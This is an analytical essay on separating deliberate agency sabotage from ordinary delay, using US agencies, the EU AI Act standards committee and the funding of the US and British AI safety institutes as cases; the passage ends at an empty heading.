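A president who dislikes a rule can tell the agency to repeal it, but the agency must then give reasons, take comments and defend the repeal in court. *Structural Deregulation* (2021), by the law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, describes a less visible method, in which the president erodes an agency's staffing, leadership, resources, expertise or reputation until it can no longer do the work Congress gave it. American law does little to stop this, because courts generally treat the president as exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, and the Act's rulemaking requirements do not cover agency management or personnel. Freeman and Jacobs call President Trump's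 first term perhaps the most extreme recent case, but they also cite Nixon and Reagan and say a president of any party could do the same.

In *Administrative Sabotage*, the legal scholar David Noll defines sabotage as an agency's deliberate attempt to kill or nullify a programme that Congress told it to administer. Suppose Congress orders the tax authority to audit 10,000 high earners and provides the money. Officials who simply refuse are slacking, but if they also dismiss everyone capable of doing the audits, they are committing sabotage too, because the next head of the agency cannot restart the work even if willing.

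Noll's main example is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). In late 2017, President Trump made Mick Mulvaney its acting head. Mulvaney had sponsored a bill to abolish the bureau when he was in Congress. Under him, the CFPB delayed or withdrew major rules on subjects such as payday lending. It also lost at least 129 of its 1,600 employees in 13 months, but a loss of 8 per cent is too small to explain why several major rules stopped. Mulvaney's reluctance explains those delays better. The departures would matter more to a successor who wanted to write rules.

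### The traces that each method leaves

Vacancies are easy to trace because public nomination and confirmation dates show whether a seat was waiting for the president to name someone or for the Senate to vote. A study by Christina Kinane, which Noll cites, found that before 1998 presidents were less likely to fill posts in areas where they wanted to shrink policy. Dismissal dates are also public, and an observer can compare them with the votes that came just before. Early in 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board and two members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Both bodies lost the quorum they needed for most of their formal work, according to *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2025).

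A hiring freeze widens the gap between the number of posts a body has money for and the number of people it employs. A lack of suitable applicants can have the same effect, so the order that imposed the freeze is needed to establish the cause. Moving an office can also make staff leave, even if no posts are abolished. When the Bureau of Land Management asked staff to move from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, more than 87 per cent of them resigned or retired.

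Freezes on new rules are public, but they are weak evidence of intent. On 20 January 2017 the White House told agencies to postpone for 60 days any published rule that had not yet taken effect. Heinzerling (2018), in *Unreasonable Delays*, notes that Reagan began this practice and that every administration since has used it to some extent. A new president can reasonably want two months to read the previous president's rules. The agencies' actions after the 60 days are more revealing, because in 2017 some suspended rules indefinitely.

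#### Two repeals for every new rule

Added procedure increases the work each rule requires without removing anyone. In January 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to identify two existing rules for repeal for every new one they proposed, and to keep the costs of their rules within a limit. His 2025 order raised the number to ten, though guidance documents also count, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s Unified Agenda of deconstruction* (2025).

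Suppose body B's rule takes 240 person-months and each repeal takes 80. B's four employees would need:

- no repeals: 240 / 4 = 60 months
- two repeals: (240 + 160) / 4 = 100 months
- ten repeals: (240 + 800) / 4 = 260 months

The real burden may be smaller, since an agency can pick old rules to repeal that nobody defends. But repealing a contested rule is slow, because the agency has to overcome the evidence it collected when it wrote the rule.

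Shapiro (2019), in *Rulemaking Inaction and the Failure of Administrative Law*, credits the 2017 order with stopping new regulation across the government. He cites a count of 67 deregulatory actions and three regulatory ones that year. The count doesn't isolate the order's effect, because Trump had also appointed agency heads who wanted fewer rules. Reagan issued no such order, yet OSHA produced no new health standards for five years of his presidency. Shapiro describes the two people who led OSHA during those years as extremely hostile to its mission.

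### Five years without a quorum

The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from federal employees who say the government wrongly dismissed or punished them. It decides cases rather than writing rules, but its decisions are easy to count, and the law was clear about what it could not do during its vacancies.

The president nominates the board's three members and the Senate confirms them. Two members make a quorum. One seat fell vacant in March 2015 and stayed empty for the rest of President Obama's term. A second member left on 6 January 2017. The third served alone until his term ended on 28 February 2019, which left the board with no members.

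Administrative judges kept issuing initial decisions while the board lacked a quorum, and either side could then petition the board for review. The MSPB's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Lack of Board Quorum* (2019) explains that the board's staff still registered and processed these petitions, but nobody could decide them. An agency that lost before a judge could therefore file a petition and leave the employee waiting for years. From May 2018 the board's clerk could let petitioners withdraw their cases, but this only helped those willing to give up.

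The quorum was missing for almost 62 months, and responsibility shifted during that time. President Trump nominated nobody for the first 14 months, until 12 March 2018. By that June he had named three people, one for each seat. The Senate, which his own party controlled, confirmed none of them in the remaining 31 months of his term. The last 13 months fell under President Biden. Noll counts the first 14 months as sabotage by failing to appoint. The dates prove only that Trump could have acted sooner, and most of the gap came after he had sent names to the Senate.

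The US Merit Systems Protection Board regained its quorum on 4 March 2022 and started deciding cases quickly, according to its *Lack of Quorum and the Inherited Inventory*.

| Date | Old cases still waiting | Total decided since March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2022 | 3,793 | 0 |
| 30 September 2022 | 3,284 | 528 |
| 30 September 2023 | 1,884 | 2,027 |
| 30 September 2024 | 226 | 4,368 |
| 31 March 2025 | 9 | 4,852 |

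The lack of a quorum had clearly stopped the decisions, but restoring it did not return the board to normal. Clearing the old cases took three years, and Government Executive (2022) calculated late that year that it would take five at the board's initial pace. The new members had inherited more than five years of delay caused by others, and they went from about 75 decisions a month in their first seven months to about 195 a month in the year to September 2024. Someone who looked only at the first months might have called them slow or half-hearted.

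### A battery standard and a commission of one

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) lost its quorum while one of its rules was pending. On 30 April 2025 its members voted 3–2 to publish a proposed standard for the lithium-ion batteries in e-bikes and e-scooters, which can catch fire or explode. Within days President Trump dismissed the three Democrats who had voted for it. The two remaining Republicans voted on 13 May to withdraw the proposal, according to the CPSC's *Draft Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Establish a Safety Standard* (2025).

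The commissioners who withdrew the Consumer Product Safety Commission's proposed lithium-ion battery standard had opposed publishing it from the start, according to Keller and Heckman's *CPSC Withdraws Lithium-Ion Battery Rulemaking* (2025). But Covington's *The CPSC Under Presidential Control* (2026) says that all five members supported the substance of the standard. Publishing the proposal immediately would have violated the president's recent order that independent agencies first send their rules to OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations. Bicycle Retailer (2025) reported that the acting chairman, Peter Feldman, claimed that earlier commissions had not acted lawfully on batteries and that White House review would move the rule forward.

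Staff put the draft to a new vote in August 2025, and by late September the CPSC was sending it to OIRA. The commission published the proposal on 24 June 2026, almost 14 months after the first vote. Covington attributes most of the delay to the administration's review, which it says led to no substantive changes.

The missing quorum probably had little to do with the delay. One of the two Republicans resigned on 22 August 2025, leaving Feldman as the only member. Just before that, the two had transferred nearly all the commission's powers to the chairman, including the power to publish proposals and final rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *CPSC* (2025). Feldman later approved the battery proposal alone. The commission could not delegate its power to issue certain subpoenas, and Covington doubts that a rule adopted by one commissioner would survive in court. Still, the CPSC had found a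 way to do what its remaining leaders wanted, so a lost quorum does not always fully excuse delay.

Trump named a first candidate for the empty seats on 2 October 2025, six weeks after the quorum was lost. Ellis (2026) reports in *CPSC Restores Quorum Following Senate Confirmation of Two New Commissioners* that the Senate confirmed two later nominees on 7 August 2026. The second took office on 8 September, when the battery standard was still a proposal.

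The president's intent is harder to determine. The dismissed members said he had targeted them for their votes on batteries and their objections to staff cuts. A leaked budget draft from the same spring would have abolished the commission and moved its functions into the health department, according to Morrison Foerster's *President Trump to CPSC Democrats*. However, a president who wanted to stop the battery standard had little reason to let it come out unchanged. The sequence fits better with a wish to control the commission than with a wish to stop this rule, although people with dangerous batteries still waited another year.

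### Four figures for one budget

Four figures matter in an agency's budget: the amount the president requests, the amount Congress appropriates, the amount the president's budget office releases, and the amount the agency spends. Each gap between one figure and the next points to a different decision-maker, but news reports often give only one figure.

| Gap | Where to look first | Example |
|---|---|---|
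| Requested and appropriated | Congress, if it gave less than the president asked for; the president, if the request was low | In 2017 the White House sought deep cuts at the EPA, and Congress raised its funding by about 9 per cent |
| Appropriated and released | The president's budget office | In 2019 the office withheld military aid that Congress had voted for Ukraine |
| Released and spent | The agency's leaders, or a superior who has stopped them from hiring | The audit regulator's repeated underspending |

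Suppose the president requests $100 million for an agency, Congress appropriates $90 million, the budget office releases $70 million and the agency spends $60 million. The agency is $40 million short of the request, but Congress caused only a quarter of that. A campaign for a larger appropriation would not address the biggest gap, the $20 million that the budget office did not release. If the agency's leaders had asked the White House for $130 million, the published request would also not show the $30 million that the president refused to include.

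Withholding money can be illegal. GAO concluded that the budget office broke the law when it held back aid to Ukraine, because the Impoundment Control Act forbids refusing to spend what Congress has appropriated. Noll thinks Congress would probably never have noticed the hold without a whistleblower.

An agency that spends its whole budget may still be losing capacity. The EPA used part of its larger 2017 appropriation to pay staff to leave, and by September 2018 nearly 1,600 had left, including some of its most senior scientists. Someone who checked only the four totals would have thought the agency was growing.

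Some bodies don't depend on Congress for money, but their heads can still create a shortage. The CFPB draws its funds from the Federal Reserve, and in January 2018 its acting director, Mick Mulvaney, requested nothing. He also ran the president's budget office at the time, so it makes little sense to ask whether the body or its superior made that choice.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In early 2025 the Trump administration offered about two million civil servants pay until September if they agreed to resign, and warned that those who stayed might lose their jobs. By mid-February about 65,000 had reportedly accepted. At the US Agency for International Development, which distributed foreign aid, the administration reportedly planned to keep about 290 of 10,000 employees. An agency with 3 per cent of its staff cannot do most of its former work, whatever its remaining leaders want. At the Consumer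 Financial Protection Bureau, the new acting head closed the headquarters and ordered all work to stop, so its output would have fallen even if nobody had left.

Rule counts do not yet show the separate effect of these losses. By early September 2025 agencies had finished 1,767 rules, which put them on course for about 2,570 that year, the lowest total on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Deep state on life support as Trump cuts regulations at ‘record’ rate* (2025). But the president had asked for fewer rules and ordered ten repeals for each new one, so fully staffed agencies would probably have set a record low too.

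Repeals would be a better test because the administration wants them and they also need lawyers and economists. If the agencies that lost the most staff are also the slowest to finish repeals of similar difficulty, reluctance cannot easily explain the delay. That would support Bednar's prediction that lost capacity will limit the president's own agenda.

### Thrift, neglect and intent

Supporters of cuts have a serious case, because voters may elect a president who promised a smaller government, and some agencies have more staff than they need. Mulvaney told a bank association that the CFPB had changed under him because "elections do have consequences". Freeman and Jacobs accept part of this case. They say that a new president may appoint nearly 4,000 officials, pause unfinished rules and propose a leaner civil service, and that they do not object to downsizing itself.

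Noll answers that Congress as a whole represents practically the same voters as the president, and that a law has survived far more scrutiny than one person's opinion of it. A president who wants to end a programme should therefore ask Congress to do so. He allows for extreme exceptions, such as a president who had undermined the Fugitive Slave Act before the Civil War. His answer is convincing for programmes that Congress has required, but weaker where a statute only permits an agency to write a rule, because Congress has then left the choice open.

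Legislatures also underfund agencies without meaning to obstruct them. Congress reduced the FDA's capacity by leaving pay rises unfunded, but nobody may have wanted the drop in device inspections that followed.

A body may also blame its superior for delay it would have chosen anyway. The CPSC's two remaining members could point to the president's order, but they had voted against publication before anyone made them withdraw the proposal. It helps to check whether the body did what it still could. Leaders who wanted a rule should have asked for the missing staff, submitted a draft for clearance, or kept working on the parts that needed no permission.

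Proof of intent is rare because, as Noll notes, officials can easily invent a technical reason for a cut, and courts usually presume that the government acted properly. Freeman and Jacobs would ask whether a change that weakens an agency had a legitimate purpose other than weakening it. Several kinds of evidence bear on that:

- *Statements made to friendly audiences.* Mulvaney boasted to donors that moving an Agriculture Department office to Kansas City had caused a wave of retirements.
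- *Cuts that save nothing.* An official who says the aim is thrift should be able to show the savings. Leaving a seat on a three-member board empty saves one salary and can stop thousands of cases.
- *Cuts that fall on one unit.* If a superior removes the team working on a disputed rule while the rest of the agency grows, a general shortage of money cannot be the reason.
- *Obstacles that outlast their justification.* A 60-day review that continues for two years needs a new explanation.

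By these standards, the EPA buyouts are fairly strong evidence that the administration wanted a smaller agency, because it used money from Congress to make a cut that Congress had refused. They are much weaker evidence about any single EPA rule. The MSPB's first 14 months without a nominee are weaker evidence still, because a seat had also been empty under Obama and new presidents have many posts to fill.

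A legislature can protect a body without proving what the body's superior intended. It can let members stay until successors arrive, or require minimum spending on a task, as the FDA's fee law did. Noll prefers such changes to individual programmes over new procedures for every agency, which would also slow officials acting in good faith. These changes would not solve every problem, because the legislature may itself cause the delay. Covington describes how the CPSC could lose its quorum again if the president and the Senate majority belong to different parties. The president could dismiss the other party's commissioners, and the Senate could refuse to confirm replacements.

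## Late standards and guidance under the European Union's AI Act

The experts on the committee that writes standards for the European Union's AI Act work for other organisations, and national standards bodies hold the votes. Nobody on the committee can order the others to work faster, and it has no chairman whom a president could dismiss. Anyone who calls such a committee unwilling has to say which members were unwilling and how they delayed the rest.

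The EU published the AI Act in July 2024. Its heaviest duties fall on providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that employers, schools and police use to make decisions about people, and systems that keep products such as lifts safe. These duties include managing risks, checking data quality, keeping logs and allowing for human oversight. Providers can comply without following a harmonised standard, but Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and closely follows the committee drafting the standards, calls that route more complex and costly.

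### Who sits on the committee and who pays

CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021, and experts join it through their national standards bodies. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, says it has hundreds of experts from 35 countries and is the largest committee that anyone in the standards community has seen. About 200 people registered for its plenary meeting in November 2025. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who advise on the law but do not vote or draft.

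The EU pays some of the cost of taking part in standards work. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it gives an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer group ANEC and €366,000 to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). That money has to cover all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The Commission also funds a programme that has paid more than €7 million to over 900 experts in information technology standards, or roughly €8,000 each.

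Such sums don't buy much of a specialist's time. In its slides for a CEN-CENELEC (2026) event, ETUC complains that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. It also points out that it doesn't have 34 experts, one for each national body with a vote.

In the delay formula, the hours that participants can or will give replace the number of staff and the share assigned. An expert who attends one meeting in three may be busy, unfunded or uninterested, and the attendance list looks the same in each case. The committee's leaders also can't move people between texts the way OSHA did when it wanted its ergonomics standard finished. By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body. One of them sets out what a professional AI ethicist should be able to do, a subject the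 Commission had not requested. That document is weak evidence that the committee had spare capacity, because the people who wrote it may not have been able to help the cybersecurity group.

### What 400 objections cost

Because a working group needs consensus, any participant can create work by objecting. In late 2025 the group writing the risk-management standard was reviewing more than 400 "reconsideration requests", according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). If each request took 20 minutes and the group met for six hours a week, it would have needed about 22 weeks to deal with them all.

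The group would need those 22 weeks whether 200 careful members had sent two requests each or ten determined members had sent 40 each. To judge motives, an outsider would need to know who sent the requests and what they asked for. But CEN and CENELEC keep working documents confidential, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation.

### A timetable of under two years

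The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note last updated in October 2026. They missed that date. In April 2025, Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reported that the standards, by then expected in August, would not be ready until 2026.

The Commission revised its request in June 2025. The Parliament's researchers say that it moved the deadline to August 2025, but JTC 21's secretariat gave the date as August 2026 in a presentation to national officials, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025). The later date is more plausible, because the earlier one would have allowed only about two months. Most of the standards missed both deadlines.

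The original deadline gave the committee about 23 months. European standards take six years on average, The Brussels Times reported, and even the target in the Commission's reform plan is four years. Missing that deadline is therefore very weak evidence that anybody wanted to miss it.

Later forecasts slipped too. In its April 2025 newsletter, ETUC expected drafts to go out for public consultation over the summer. In September the secretariat expected the first mature drafts in the last quarter, and by December the committee planned several of the consultations for early 2026. The table compares the position in December 2025 with the latest known status.

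| Subject | December 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry | Published in July, cited in October |
| Risk management | Group reviewing more than 400 requests | Under development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Enquiry planned for January 2026 | Under development, as three separate parts |
| Accuracy and robustness | Enquiry planned for February 2026 | Under development |
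| Cybersecurity | Group redrafting after the Commission's comments | Under development |
| Datasets | Working draft expected around the new year | Under development |
| Bias | Working draft expected around the new year | Under development |
| Conformity assessment | Enquiry planned by February 2026 | Under development |

"Under development" covers everything from a rough draft to a text that has passed its enquiry, so the label doesn't show how close the other standards are to completion. On 2 December 2026, the law firm Arthur Cox still reported in its *Horizon Scanner* (2026) that the quality-management standard was the first the Commission had cited for the Act.

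### New subject, new drafters

At the November 2025 plenary, Commission officials attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. The Commission had set the timetable, so it had a reason to prefer an explanation based on problems within the committee, but the committee's own accounts support that explanation. Its secretariat told national officials that the standards were the first of their kind and that many of the experts were new to drafting. In its December newsletter, ETUC asked for more contributions to the standard on datasets.

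A committee can therefore have hundreds of members and still lack capacity. Newcomers need training, and each can comment on every draft. More money for participation might slow the work at first, unless it paid for people who already understood the technology and knew how to write a standard.

The novelty of AI can't fully explain the delays, because the system is evidently slow with familiar subjects too. Smith points out that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade, and he lists delays under the EU's laws on medical devices, radio equipment and machinery. The system would probably have been late with AI even if every member had wanted to move quickly.

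### An early request for an unfinished law

The Commission sent its request 14 months before the EU published the Act, so the committee began writing detailed requirements for the law while Parliament and the member states were still changing its text. After publication, the committee had nine months left.

The Commission also took a long time to explain what it wanted. In February 2025, 21 months after the request and two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each should cover. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the review helped to "clarify the expectations from the Commission".

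The Commission had also ruled out adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI systems, because it judged that the standard's concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. That may well have been right, but adopting the standard would have saved the committee much of the work on quality management.

The June 2025 revision of the request is a weaker excuse. According to its text, the European Commission had already announced the plan to revise in its work programme for 2024. The secretariat's list of difficulties leaves out the request, although the list comes from a presentation to national officials, which is not an obvious place to criticise the Commission.

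### Whether large firms gained from slowness

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the AI standards. The Commission replied that, according to a survey, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts, and that the work needs industry's technical knowledge.

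The survey doesn't settle the matter, because it counts experts without showing who drafts, who can attend every meeting or who pays the independent experts. The Commission can't check the complaint against a list of employers either, because the committee's online platform shows it only which national body appointed each expert. Some facts count against simple dominance. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group.

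The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. Her inquiry concerned transparency and accountability, so its outcome is not evidence for or against deliberate delay.

A firm has a reason to slow a standard only if it expects the legal duties to wait as well. Suppose that complying costs a firm €2 million with a standard and €3 million without one. If the standard is late and lawmakers postpone the duties until it is ready, the firm saves €1 million and pays only €1 million. With q as the probability that they do so:

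expected cost of a late standard = 3 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 3 − 2q

This is below €2 million only if q is above 50 per cent. A large firm whose lawyers could manage for €2.2 million without a standard would gain from delay if q were above 17 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a large firm might gamble on delay when a small one would not.

The dates make this a poor explanation of the early slippage. When CEN and CENELEC confirmed in April 2025 that they would be late, a Commission spokesman mentioned only temporary guidance to help firms comply. The Commission first proposed postponing the duties in November 2025. Firms may have guessed earlier, since Smith mentions claims that the Commission was considering a delay, but most of the time had gone by then. After November, q was high, and anyone inclined to drag out the work had a much stronger reason to do so.

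The case for capture is weak by the test that Carpenter and Moss set. Critics have shown that some firms had a motive and a seat on the committee, but not that those firms deliberately slowed or weakened a particular draft. A shortage of experienced drafters and a very short timetable better explain the missed dates of 2025.

### What the October measures changed

On 30 September 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. At a meeting on 14–16 October, the Board asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard that passed its public enquiry to be published without a formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target.

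The drafting group was to consist of experts who were already active, so the measures changed how people worked without adding anyone. Their effect therefore helps show why the work was slow. A small group should have moved the six drafts quickly if members had mainly been losing time in large meetings. If the problem was that too few people knew how to write the requirements, that shortage would still have limited progress.

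A year later, none of the six had been published. This is mild evidence that large meetings were not the main obstacle. The evidence is only mild because the small group's drafts still had to go back to the working groups for comments, where the old disagreements could resume. Soon after the committee got its faster procedure, it also had less reason to hurry, because the Commission proposed postponing the duties five weeks after the October meeting.

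The measures also can't be why the working group agreed on the quality-management draft. ETUC's November newsletter records that the group agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October, the day the board's meeting began. Permission to skip the formal vote may have saved time afterwards.

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, is the closest thing to a comparison task. The same working group, under the same leadership, was also responsible for the risk-management standard, which was still held up by hundreds of requests. Quality management has established methods, even if the Act's version differs, whereas the risk-management standard has to cover risks to fundamental rights as well as safety. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced publication on 30 July 2026, 38 months after the standard was requested. That is faster than the reform plan's four-year target. The group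 could evidently finish a standard when its members agreed on what to write, so a general unwillingness to produce standards is unlikely.

#### Why members objected to going faster

Several committee members warned that the October measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a law firm's summary. The fast-tracked drafts included those on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. JTC 21's chair then wrote an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

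Even members who didn't want delay had reason to protest, because a small drafting group takes influence away from everybody outside it. A consumer advocate who feared a weak text had as much reason to object as a company that feared a strict one, and so did an expert who thought the drafts weren't ready. Under the new procedure, the committee would deal with comments from the public enquiry only in the standard's next version, so a mistake spotted at that stage could stay in the first version for years.

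Protest is therefore almost as likely from willing members as from reluctant ones, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change an observer's opinion of which they are. An observer would learn more from whether the objectors offered another way to save time. The episode does show that the national bodies on the Technical Board, at least, were willing to accept a conflict with their own experts to get the standards out.

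### The Commission's own late work

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. In mid-December 2025 the Commission was still holding workshops to collect views. It published a draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, 15 weeks after the deadline, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

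The Commission directs its own staff, so it can't blame volunteers for the late guidelines. It was busy with other guidance under the Act, including a code of practice on labelling AI-generated content and advice on reporting serious incidents. But 11 weeks before the deadline, it had proposed postponing the duties that the guidelines explain, which made the guidelines less urgent. The dates are equally consistent with an office that was overworked and one that had stopped hurrying.

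The Commission's decision on *common specifications* is better evidence of choice. These are requirements that it may write itself when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it told the Ombudsman that it was "concerned by the delay" but was not planning to write any. It said that it valued the consensus of industry and society, that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps, and that its staff had the expertise to review the standards. The Commission therefore chose not to use a legal alternative to waiting for the committee, though its staff's expertise doesn't prove that it could have produced specifications in time, because writing requirements takes more people than reviewing them.

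By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, so JTC 21 could not be blamed if those standards were missing in 2028. The Commission instead points providers to a voluntary code of practice.

### Member states without an authority

National governments were late as well. They had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would supervise providers and approve the organisations that test certain high-risk systems. The law that later postponed the high-risk duties cites the delay in setting up these authorities as one of its grounds, but does not distinguish governments that could not agree on an authority from those that did not try.

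Börzel and colleagues found that both powerful states and inefficient ones break EU law more often, which is a reason to expect that the delays have a mixture of causes. All governments faced the same deadline, so they are easier to compare than American agencies, which have different laws. A government that sent a bill to its parliament early and lost months to a coalition dispute has a different problem from one that never drafted a bill. A government that named an authority on time but gave it no staff would count as punctual, even though the authority could not supervise anyone.

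The missing authorities also contributed to the postponement, so the late standards don't fully explain it. Even if JTC 21 had finished everything by August 2026, some countries would still have had nobody to enforce the rules or approve testing bodies. The two delays acted together, like staffing and priorities in the delay formula, so we can't sensibly say what share of the postponement each caused.

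### How the duties moved

The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said the purpose was to have "standards, specifications and guidelines" in place before the high-risk rules applied, and denied that the Commission was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Commission itself was responsible for writing the specifications and guidelines.

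Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026. The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as recruitment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
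| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The regulation justifies the new dates on the grounds that standards and national authorities were late and that common specifications and other guidance were missing. Part of the justification is therefore the absence of documents that the Commission had said it did not plan to write.

### Did delay reward those who wanted it?

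The deal gave more time to firms that wanted it, and the executives quoted in ITPro's *This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market* welcomed it. A Norwegian member of JTC 21 wrote in Digi.no's *Forsinkelsen av KI-forordningen er en gave. Ikke kast den bort* that many people were relieved, compliance teams were putting their plans away, and developers were glad to avoid the documentation, but insisted that the requirements had not changed.

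Some of the benefit to providers will outlast the postponement. A provider that has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change. The later date extends this exemption to stand-alone systems first sold during the additional 16 months. Firms that had already spent money preparing for August 2026 gained much less, and the people these systems assess will wait longer for protection.

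None of this shows that the firms that gained from the delay caused it. Carpenter's model of the drug agency undermined that kind of inference from benefit to intent. Firms could also seek changes more directly by lobbying lawmakers. UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, citing Politico, reports that Siemens was among the main supporters of taking machinery out of the Act's scope. The Omnibus largely did this by moving the AI requirements for machinery into separate rules that should apply by August 2028. Its stated reason was overlap between two laws, so a company that wanted this change did not need to delay a standard.

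The Commission's first version of the postponement tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support, which would have created a much stronger temptation to delay. Members who could withhold consensus from a draft would also have had some power over when the law applied, so q in the earlier calculation would have been close to 100 per cent. The final regulation sets fixed dates instead, which lowers q again, though firms have now seen lawmakers move the dates once.

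The quality-management standard took about a year to go from an agreed draft to citation in the Official Journal. At that pace, a working group must agree its draft by December 2026 to have a cited standard when the first duties begin on the fixed date of 2 December 2027. Providers will also need time before then to put the standard into practice.

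## Government AI safety institutes in the United States and Britain

The American and British offices that test AI models have directors and annual budgets and answer to politicians, so it should be easier to find out who decided what than it is with the EU's committee of volunteers. Both offices concentrate on *frontier models*, the most capable current AI systems. Neither can make binding rules, and AI companies give them access voluntarily.

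### What CAISI does

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a mandate more focused on national security and foreign AI, according to the think tank IFP. By November 2026 CAISI had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.

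CAISI tests American models under agreements with their developers, evaluates Chinese models and works on voluntary standards. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it.

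CAISI also has no statute of its own. In February 2026, four senators introduced a bill to give it one, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. Until such a bill passes, the administration can change CAISI's name, leadership and tasks largely as it likes.

### Seven figures for one small office

Estimates of CAISI's money range from $10 million to $100 million a year, mainly because they measure different things.

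| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's appropriation for the 2026 fiscal year |
| $11 million | The starting point for NIST's 2027 request |
| About $15 million | The 2026 appropriation plus half of a two-year loan |
| $20 million | The yearly amount a House bill would authorise |
| $28 million | The president's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate of the cost of all CAISI's assigned tasks |
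| $100 million | The yearly amount that one congressman wanted to authorise |

The $15 million is the best estimate of what CAISI could spend in 2026. IFP reached it by adding half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund to the $10 million appropriation. The $11 million starting point and the $28 million request come from NIST's own slides, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). NIST does not explain in the slides why the starting point is $1 million above the appropriation, and IFP gives the request as $27 million, but both differences are too small to matter here.

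An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wrote the House bill, called its $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he conceded nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million, so the figure reflects that rule more than anyone's view of CAISI's needs.

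IFP based its cost estimates on the tasks in the administration's AI Action Plan. It estimated that a limited CAISI, able to run basic tests and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do all the tasks would cost $84 million. IFP wants a bigger CAISI, and its figures depend on its own assumptions about staffing. Even so, $15 million is less than three fifths of the lower estimate, which suggests that CAISI cannot do all its tasks.

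NIST's slides give no headcount for CAISI, but IFP's assumptions allow a rough estimate. It puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, adds 10 per cent for other overheads, and then adds 18 per cent of the total for contracts and computing:

$15 million / ($350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18) ≈ 33 people

Transformer reports that Britain's institute has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, and a British minister says the British institute has over a hundred technical experts. An estimate of a few dozen people at CAISI is therefore plausible.

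The 2027 budget request would more than double CAISI's funding while cutting funding for NIST's laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI's share of the laboratory budget would rise from 1.3 to 3.8 per cent, so the administration does not seem to be trying to deprive CAISI of money. But CAISI had not received the increase by November, when ABC News still reported its allocation as $10 million a year, so nobody can yet run the resource test.

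### How the reports stopped

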